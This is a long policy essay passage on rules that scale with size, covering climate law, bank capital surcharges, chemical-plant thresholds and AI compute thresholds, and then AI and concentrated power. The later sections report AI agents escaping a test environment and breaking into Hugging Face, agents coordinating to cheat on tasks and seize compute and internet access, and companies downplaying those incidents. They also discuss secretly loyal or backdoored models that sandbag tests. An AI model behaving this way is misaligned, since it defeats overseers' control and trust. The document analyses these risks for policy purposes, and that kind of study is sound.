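The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, extended the reasoning to all countries in an opinion on 23 July 2025. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, had led the campaign for it. The judges held unanimously that states must use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that governments aren't free to set their Paris targets as low as they like. A state that fails to act, for example by continuing to subsidise or license fossil fuels, may be breaking international law and may owe compensation. The court said that scientists can estimate each state's contribution, and that an injured state can hold any one of the responsible states to account even though others also contributed. Some of these duties also apply to countries that have left the climate treaties.

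The opinion is not binding, and the United States and China do not accept the court's general authority to hear cases against them. Its effects so far are modest. In January 2026 a Dutch court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island, and ordered it to set binding emission targets. That ruling rested mainly on European human rights law, so it can't be credited mainly to the opinion. When Vanuatu sought a UN resolution to put the opinion into practice, the American government urged other countries to oppose it. Courts seem able to restrain governments that already obey them, but some of the largest emitters are not among those governments.

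### The high seas

The ocean beyond national waters covers nearly half the planet, and until recently nobody had general authority to protect its wildlife. The High Seas Treaty, adopted in 2023, came into force on 17 January 2026. Members can create protected areas there by a three-quarters vote if they can't reach consensus. A country that objects may opt out only on certain grounds. Members must also assess the environmental effects of new activities before they start.

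This problem is more like ozone depletion than climate change. A 2018 study found that fleets from China, Taiwan, Japan, Indonesia, Spain and South Korea did about 80% of the fishing on the high seas, and satellites can track many of their ships. But the treaty must not undermine the bodies that already regulate fishing, shipping and seabed mining, and each country polices its own vessels. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. There will be no evidence of whether ships stay out of protected areas until members create them.

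### Institutions for the planet

Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, see these troubles as a mismatch between problems and institutions. In *Children of a Modest Star* (2024) they argue that the nation state is the wrong size for much of what it does. They would give each task to the smallest unit that can handle it. Most tasks would go down to regions and cities, while a few, such as managing the atmosphere and preventing pandemics, would go up to planetary bodies, each with binding authority over its task alone.

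They do not want a world state, and a body with one task and no army would frighten fewer people than Craig's monopoly of force. The plan still has to get past the governments that would lose powers in both directions. It would also be hard to keep the atmospheric body's task small, because somebody must divide up any ceiling it sets on CO2. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, or about 18 tonnes for each person alive. At current rates the average American would use that up in little more than a year and the average Indian in about eight. Equal shares would force an economic revolution on the United States, while shares based on present emissions would require India to stay poor.

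### Whose energy to limit

The strongest moral objection to Heinberg's principle comes from people who have too little physical power. About 730 million people have no electricity, and some two billion cook over wood, charcoal or dung, whose smoke kills many of them. A limit on energy would limit their access to refrigerators and hospital lights. Todd Moss, who runs the Energy for Growth Hub in Washington, has calculated that if sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa tripled its electricity use and generated all the extra power from gas, world emissions would rise by less than 1%. Yet development lenders have refused to finance gas plants in Africa while their own countries went on burning gas.

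This defeats a uniform limit, but Heinberg didn't propose one, since his rations would apply to the rich. There also seems to be enough energy for everyone. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a decent life, with good housing, health care, schooling and transport, needs only about 500 watts of delivered energy per person if everyone has efficient equipment. The world average is about 1,700 watts. Their estimate assumes that the best technology spreads rapidly and that energy is shared very equally, and neither is close to happening. It therefore shows that the limit is physically possible, but gives little evidence about whether people would accept it.

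Within a country, a government that charges for carbon emissions can protect the poor by returning the revenue. Suppose nine households each emit 5 tonnes of CO2 a year, a tenth, richer household emits 30, and the government charges $50 a tonne. The nine pay $250 each and the rich household pays $1,500, a total of $3,750. If the government returns $375 to every household, the nine end up $125 better off and the rich one $1,125 worse off, and all ten still have a reason to emit less.

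No government can do the same between countries, because nobody collects the money. Poorer countries must ask for it instead. Carbon Brief reports that governments in Antalya could not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion to help these countries adapt to warming.

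## Rules that grow stricter with size, from 2011

No authority can charge countries for their emissions, but a government can make the largest companies on its territory obey stricter rules than the others. The most carefully worked-out rule of this kind came out of the 2008 financial crisis. The failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers spread losses around the world, and governments rescued other banks because they were afraid to let them fail too. In November 2011 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators that sets common banking standards, published a method for requiring the most important banks to hold extra capital.

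### Scoring a bank

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose. A bank with $10 of capital for every $100 it lends can lose $10 before its depositors lose anything. Regulators measure capital against risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. An ordinary bank should hold at least 7% of this total in capital, and banks on the committee's list need 1 to 3.5 percentage points more.

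The Basel Committee scores banks in five categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace services such as payments, and complexity. In each category, it calculates the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks. The bank's score is the average of the five shares, with 1% counting as 100 basis points. For example, a bank with 4% of the sample's size, 3% of its cross-border activity, 2% of its links, 3% of its hard-to-replace services and 3% of its complexity has an average share of 15 ÷ 5 = 3%. It scores 300 and falls in the second of the committee's five steps.

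| Score | Extra capital | Cost to a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | $10 billion |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | $15 billion |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | $20 billion |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | $25 billion |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | $35 billion |

The fifth and top step was empty when the scheme began. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a 2013 update, that step is meant to discourage banks from growing into it. On the 2025 list, JPMorgan Chase was alone in the fourth step and the fifth was still empty.

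The categories approximate the damage a bank's failure would do, and the committee has had to adjust them. In 2013 it found that the hard-to-replace category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and the safekeeping of securities more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. The cap helps the banks that customers would find hardest to replace. A bank with 15% of those services now counts as having 5%, which lowers its total score by 200 points, or two steps.

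The scores are also relative, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change, although each bank's failure would do more damage. In 2015 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, added a second formula that compares banks with fixed totals from 2012 and 2013, so a bank's score can rise even when its rivals grow just as fast.

### How much more capital

The Federal Reserve justified its surcharge by arguing that a bank whose failure would do four times as much damage as another's should be a quarter as likely to fail, so that the expected harm is the same. If every extra 1.5 points of capital halves the chance of failure, a bank whose failure would do twice the damage needs 1.5 extra points, and one whose failure would do four times the damage needs 3. The surcharge therefore rises more slowly than the damage. Basel's steps are similar, adding 2.5 points as the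 score roughly quadruples from 130 to 530.

This principle requires a merged bank to cause less expected harm than the separate banks did. Four banks that each have a 1% yearly chance of failing and doing $100 billion of damage cause an expected $4 billion of harm a year. If they merged into one bank whose failure would do $400 billion of damage, the principle would cut its chance of failure to 0.25% and the expected harm to $1 billion. As with the thousand governors and the single ruler, scale alone doesn't justify this reduction, which makes sense only if damage grows faster than the bank does. Amy Lorenc and Jeffery Zhang found evidence in 2018 that it does, since trouble at the largest American banks slowed the economy more than the same amount of trouble spread among smaller ones.

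In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and publishes the list, reported that important banks' capital ratios had roughly doubled since 2011. The surcharge explains only a small part of this, because regulators tightened the rules for all banks in the same years. Markus Behn and Alexander Schramm made a more informative comparison, between listed banks and others, using large corporate loans. They found that the listed banks had moved to safer borrowers without cutting their lending overall.

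Credit Suisse was in the lowest surcharge step when it collapsed. At the end of 2022 its capital ratio was 14.1%, twice the ordinary minimum, but after years of scandals its clients had withdrawn about 110 billion francs in three months. Capital absorbs losses, but it doesn't prevent withdrawals. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over the bank. UBS grew by about half, and its surcharge rose from 1% to 1.5%.

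### One day a year

Many of the figures used to calculate a score describe the bank on the last day of its financial year. The 2025 list used figures from the end of 2024, and its surcharges apply from January 2027. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 340 therefore has a reason to shrink for one night at year-end, because it would need $5 billion less capital if it got its score down to 329. A bank that scores 300 would have to shrink far more to lower its surcharge.

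Banks do seem to shrink at year end. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, found that important banks in the EU cut their balance sheets by enough to lower their surcharges or stay off the list altogether. Banks usually attribute the cuts to slow business at Christmas, but that would affect unlisted banks too. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that listed banks cut certain exposures, and rebuilt them in January, about twice as strongly as other banks did. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found larger cuts at banks with more to gain from a lower score, which the season can't easily explain.

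The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, examined data for 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case that its members do this systematically. The Forum has an interest in that answer, but European findings may not hold for American banks, which report under different rules.

In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages instead of year-end figures. According to Retail Banker International, the committee preferred daily averages to monthly or quarterly ones. A bank would then have to stay smaller all year to lower its score, which is what the surcharge is meant to encourage.

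Averaging doesn't remove the jump between steps. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, which would shrink the jump for a trillion-dollar bank from $5 billion to $1 billion. Similar jumps also change how firms behave outside banking. Many French labour laws apply from the fiftieth employee, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many French firms stop at 49.

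### Users and tonnes

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their owners must assess every year how the service might spread illegal content or harm elections, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them directly and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it imposed its first such fine, €120 million, on X, formerly Twitter.

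The number of users is a reasonable proxy for a platform's power over public debate, but it is hard to count. The German fashion retailer Zalando had 83 million users but argued that only about 31 million should count, because the law covers what outside sellers post and not the goods Zalando sells itself. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2025 because Zalando could not show which customers had seen only its own goods. Telegram, a messaging service, reported 41 million users in 2024, just under the threshold, and the Commission began checking the figure. To keep the threshold current, the Commission must reset it to a tenth of the EU's population whenever that population changes by 5%.

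The EU's Seveso directive, named after an Italian town that a cloud of dioxin poisoned in 1976, also sets rules by weight for plants that store dangerous chemicals. A plant with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and write an accident prevention policy. At 25 tonnes it must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan, and inspectors normally visit every year instead of every three years. For ammonia the two thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes.

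An adding-up rule stops companies from avoiding the rules by storing smaller amounts of several substances. A plant with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower-tier threshold for each, but it still falls in the lower tier because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, and the sum only has to reach 1.

Tonnage is a better proxy for danger than user numbers or bank scores because regulators are measuring the substance that would do the harm, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. A plant that cuts its chlorine from 26 tonnes to 24 escapes the upper tier, but it also has less chlorine to leak, whereas a bank that shrinks on New Year's Eve is as dangerous as before by the middle of January. Tonnage can still mislead. A plant may hold less stock and take more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the roads. Tonnage also leaves out location, and 24 tonnes beside a school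 are worse than 26 in an empty valley.

### A ceiling on wealth

Bank surcharges and the Seveso rules make size more expensive but do not cap it. In *Limitarianism* (2024), Robeyns proposes a maximum on personal wealth. She suggests that a country with good public pensions and health care should aim for nobody to own more than about €10 million. She also proposes an ethical limit of around €1 million, which she would leave to people's consciences. Her main reasons for the €10 million political limit are that the money could meet urgent needs and that very rich people can buy influence through donations, lobbying and newspapers, whatever their intentions.

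The ceiling amounts to a wealth tax that reaches 100% at €10 million. Such a tax would raise little money in the long run, because few people would try to earn more than they could keep. Robeyns can accept the low revenue, since one of her aims is to prevent anyone from having so much power.

Her proposal is harder to apply to people whose wealth is a company. A founder who owns 60% of a firm worth €500 million could keep only 2% of the firm under a €10 million limit, so somebody else would control it. If the state took the shares, it would gain the power she lost. Giving them to employees would disperse control, but a government would have to require and enforce this. A rich couple could also keep €50 million in the family by dividing it among themselves and three children, so the limit would need something like Seveso's adding-up rule.

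No country has tried such a ceiling. In 1942 President Roosevelt asked Congress to cap after-tax income at $25,000 a year, about half a million in today's money, and Congress refused. In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a far milder measure, a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most powerful AI models chose training compute as a proxy for power. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as a first filter that should lead to closer testing, and argues that regulators should update it and combine it with other measures. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

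The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about 317,000 years to do that many. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

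| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold triggers | Testing the model, reducing its risks, securing it against theft and reporting serious incidents | Publishing a report on each new model and reporting critical incidents |
| Further duties for large companies | None | Publishing a safety framework and following it |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
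| Models below the threshold | The Commission can add a model to the list | Not covered |

The EU's maximum fine grows with a company's revenue, but California's does not. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. For a company with revenue of $500 million, California's maximum is 0.2%. California's penalty therefore becomes weaker as a company grows, the reverse of a graded rule. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill's safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

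Enforcement has barely begun. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

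That month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report.

In November, California officials were still deciding how to apply their law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists open choices such as which companies to cover and how detailed the safety frameworks should be. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

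### Models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). California's duty to report on each new model does not apply to models below that compute threshold, however capable they are. Anthropic's largest models may still have been above it.

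According to a writer quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Many later models evidently became much better while staying below the 10^26 threshold.

When the EU drafted its rules, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to ability, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Developers now gain much of a model's ability in other ways, by training it on a stronger model's output, generating artificial training data, or rewarding it for solving problems. According to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of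 ability, compared with 149 for o3.

Kaplan attributes much recent progress to better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after a year, and with fewer than the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

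Companies also have more computing power every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. A regulator with 36 evaluators would struggle with even the lower figures. A fixed threshold can thus cover many ordinary models that were trained wastefully and miss a few excellent ones that were trained well.

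Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would apply to a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit a regulator that wants to watch the leading models, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when larger ones are built. Protecting against that danger requires an absolute limit that falls as algorithms improve.

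Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as recommending 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. He said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, and that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than its rivals because it trains more efficiently.

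David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that the cutoff is about 100 times below the leading models, which use roughly 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan's disclosure, four days later, showed that some frontier models are less than ten times above it. The burden on small developers would be a good reason to reject a rule based on compute alone, but adding a revenue test like California's would remove most of that burden.

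Secret projects are also easier when they need fewer operations. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large data centres. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, and guessed that the strongest Claude models still need at least 10^26 operations.

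### Relabelling the work

Companies can also escape a compute limit by changing what they call the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which uses of compute a limit should cover if companies will do this. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because companies should be free to spend their remaining compute on safety, and because letting outsiders use the models spreads power and information. But they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Banks' year-end figures suggest they are right to expect avoidance, since those banks adjusted real balance sheets worth billions, and relabelling a computing job takes almost no effort.

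### Small and dangerous

Exempting small companies makes sense because reports and audits cost them a larger share of their income, and heavy rules can protect large companies from competition. But exemptions also give companies an advantage, and some exempt companies can do great harm. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which American banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The bank was never on the Basel list, yet the government guaranteed all its deposits because it feared the panic would spread.

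California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used this argument in 2024 when he vetoed a stricter AI bill. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later still uses the same compute threshold and adds the revenue test. A start-up with rich investors and no product can therefore avoid the heavier duties. Safe Superintelligence, which a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling anything.

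One answer is to set a lower threshold where less compute can do more harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report general models above 10^26 operations, but set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23, a thousand times lower. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, used about 10^24 operations, which is above the biological threshold but far below the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither the EU nor California makes a similar distinction in its threshold. The European Commission can still add a smaller model to its list based on what the model can do, but only if it notices the model.

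## Artificial intelligence and concentrated power, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers who set compute thresholds regulate AI models much as they regulate chlorine, as a hazard that its holder must control. But a capable enough model could also do the work of soldiers, police officers and clerks. Every ruler so far has needed such people, and they have sometimes refused orders. The Soviet officials who tried to seize power in August 1991 had tanks in Moscow, but the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

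Early warnings mostly concerned the danger from AI itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that superhuman systems might arrive within a few years and that nobody could guarantee control over them. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and he doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. As with the climate, "humanity" does not specify who would hold the power. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the journalist Franzen worried less about AI killing everybody than about some people using it to oppress and kill others.

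### Orders that nobody refuses

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research group in Oxford, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how AI might enable a coup. They considered AI well beyond that of April 2025, able to outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and to run robots that replace soldiers. They calculated that if such systems matched the human brain in efficiency by 2030, one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person.

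The simplest danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of pressure from a rival. Its suppliers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. A president could get loyal followers this way through a procurement contract, whereas the Roman dictator Sulla had to free 10,000 slaves to get followers he could trust.

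AI systems could also be secretly loyal. For example, a chief executive could replace the company's researchers with AI systems that follow instructions, then tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation could build the same loyalty into the one after it, until the company sold a model to the army. Military testers would then be looking for a flaw introduced years earlier, perhaps with weaker AI than the company's and without access to its training data. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a signal appears, though in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to detect.

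Finally, a few people could have abilities that nobody else has. Training costs are rising, governments may merge companies' projects for security, and companies already use new models for months before selling them. Inside a company, access to the strongest models may shrink to a few executives, who can demand unmonitored use by arguing that it makes them more productive. They could use the models to design weapons or to break into the army's robots. Controlling part of the army might be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have succeeded when they could keep the rest from intervening.

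Replacing only some of the people matters, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to cooperate, and each has an 80% chance of going along.

| People who must all cooperate | Chance that they all do |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 1 | 80% |

Replacing half the officers with obedient machines makes the coup about ten times as likely to succeed. The figures are calculated as if each officer decides independently. But real plotters choose their allies, and soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so the true chance with 20 officers would be higher and the increase from replacing half of them would be smaller.

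### The engineers who remain

The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that the number of people a dictator depends on can fall to zero. Dictators have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, and AI seems to offer both. But somebody has to maintain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge that work. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who came to install and remove Roman emperors. An engineer who has made a deal with a rival could delay a warning by a few hours.

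Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government's operations to AI agents within two years, and American companies will run the country's largest data centre. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company complied by switching them off for every customer until the end of the month.

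This is a real check, but it is weak where it matters most, in the United States. Washington can cut off a foreign ruler, but no foreign supplier can do the same to an American president. Gunitsky also assumes that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, while the secret loyalties that Forethought describes begin when those engineers are replaced. In the table, a ruler who needs five engineers is much more constrained than one who needs nobody, but much less constrained than one who needs an army.

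Surveillance can make it harder for officials to refuse orders even before machines replace them. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa describes officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as a quiet defence of democracy, and expects autocrats to use AI to root them out. Officials have sometimes resisted such surveillance successfully. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. According to Gunitsky, local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Autocrats may therefore struggle to impose surveillance even when it would benefit them, though in this case the officials were partly protecting their own corruption.

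### Losing power without a coup

People could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy goods. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens. The English Parliament, by comparison, gained its powers over kings by controlling money they could not raise without it. Competition would speed up the change, because a company or ministry that kept its human staff would lose to one that replaced them with AI.

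In an interview, Hadshar makes the related point that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed and may not work on institutions that run at the speed of AI. For example, a court that takes a year to rule is a weak check on an administration that can carry out its plan in a week.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, owned $432 billion in total. Share prices can fall, and 5,300 people do not act as a unit, so this is inequality more than concentrated power in the sense used here. It could become concentrated power if the founders used their part of the wealth together, for instance in elections.

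### A lead of a few months

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, asks whether a company could become more powerful than its own government. The leading AI companies are within a few months of one another, so none can dominate. Cotra argues that a lead of a few months would be a much larger advantage once AI does most of the research on AI.

Suppose that the ability of the best models, measured on some suitable scale, doubles every year. A company three months ahead then has models about 1.2 times as able as its rival's. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes them 8 times as able, and if it shortens it to half a month, 64 times. A rival that improves just as fast, but three months behind, may still be helpless against the leader during those three months.

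In that case the police and the army might depend on the company's AI for protection against everyone else's AI and against the company itself. Or the company might sell nothing and use its models to develop weapons. How likely these outcomes are depends mostly on how much automated research speeds up progress, which nobody has measured at the extreme relevant here. If experiments or chips remain a bottleneck, the company's lead stays small.

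Cotra proposes two rules, and outsiders would have to verify that companies follow them. Companies would have to sell any model that they use themselves. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. The first rule is a good way to keep insiders from pulling ahead, but it would also put the most dangerous models on sale before anyone had made them safe.

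### How much of the 23% is judgement

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its controllers intend.

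According to nonplus's figures, more than half of this risk comes from routes in which a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. In the two most likely routes, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader allies with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

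Nearly all of this is judgement. The author says the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it does not add data, and small changes to the parts can change the total a lot. A hypothetical route with five steps, all of which have to happen, has a 24% chance if each step has a 75% chance, 12% if each has a 65% chance, and 44% if each has an 85% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether a step that has never happened has a 65%, 75% or 85% chance.

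The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Someone who thinks the first has a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happens, should put this danger at about 7% (0.23 × 0.6 × 0.5). That figure leaves out other dangerous cases, since a few people might also seize power with AI that later escapes their control. The 23% is more than four times the 5% that Caplan gave for a lasting totalitarian world government, but the two figures describe different events, and neither is based on a record of past cases.

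The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. It depends on the claim that governments can see what companies are doing, which Forethought's earlier report gives reason to doubt. In April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform in tests. The 8% estimate is too low if governments cannot see what companies are doing. But if they can, any remedy that gives the government the strongest models makes the larger part of the risk worse. One reader of Cotra's essay made this point, and expected the executive branch to take control of the companies long before a company could overpower the state.

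### Few developers or many

Some people would let only a few closely supervised developers build the strongest systems. Their best argument starts from Bostrom's hypothesis that some inventions would let almost anyone cause mass destruction. A regulator can inspect five companies but cannot recall a model that a million people have downloaded. Developers with fewer rivals are also under less pressure to rush, and Cotra notes that keeping several companies evenly matched leaves each less time for safety work.

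The technologist Ramez Naam, whose family left Egypt when it was a dictatorship, takes the opposite side in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI to spread widely. He argues that hospitals and small firms need strong AI to find the holes in their own software before attackers do, and that different developers' models can check one another. He does not think AI is a natural monopoly, because customers can easily switch between models. He also argues that the controls others propose would raise the risk of totalitarianism. In an earlier essay, he contrasted widely spread AI with a future in which one supremely powerful AI keeps everybody safe because trustworthy people happened to build it first. He wrote that history gave him little hope of that.

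Restrictors can answer that having many models does not ensure independent judgments, because developers train their models in similar ways and the models may share faults. Cotra raises the possibility that AI systems running the American and Chinese armies could cooperate against both governments. Defenders also have to fix every weakness because an attacker needs only one, and protecting people from a new virus takes much longer than patching software.

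Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Some people think the evidence is already sufficient. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The Problem*, argue that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that with present methods the expected result is human extinction. A year later, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pointed to that summer's incidents, in which groups of OpenAI's agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire computing resources and internet access. The incidents show that agents can seek resources nobody meant them to have, but not that any of them could have killed everyone. The two camps disagree about the step from one to the other.

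Naam has a good reply here, since the agents belonged to a leading closed company, the kind of developer the other camp would trust. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves complain that OpenAI disclosed the events late and at first implied they were less serious than they were. Restricting AI to a few developers is only as safe as the supervision, which failed in this case.

The two camps disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Naam thinks several competing companies with closed models are much better than one, and would add open models. Forethought also wants several developers, and wants many independent groups to have access to strong models. It would have governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Both sides can therefore support giving courts, legislatures, auditors and opposition parties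 access through a company's servers, which the company can cut off if somebody misuses it. They still disagree about releasing the strongest models for anybody to copy, which cannot be undone.

Wide access to AI also has political uses. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) expects citizens to use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) finds that AI gives authoritarian rulers scale, speed and efficiency, but also makes it harder for them to hide corruption. Publicity helps only where somebody can act on it, as auditors and courts could against Brazil's mayors.

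### Madison with four parties

In *The Digital Gorilla*, the Harvard scholars Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) try to design a system of checks and balances for AI based on the American one. They argue that lawmakers write contradictory rules because they keep classifying AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure. They propose treating some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and enterprises. As with states and companies, this status depends on what the systems do, so it does not require believing that AI is conscious or deserves rights.

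Each of the four actors can hold five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they believe), authoritative and physical. The scholars use this grid to look for where AI has upset an older balance of power. They would spread authority over several levels of government, as in a federation, and give the actors permanent ways to restrain one another. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies.

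Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and criticise treating it as if it were a separate species.

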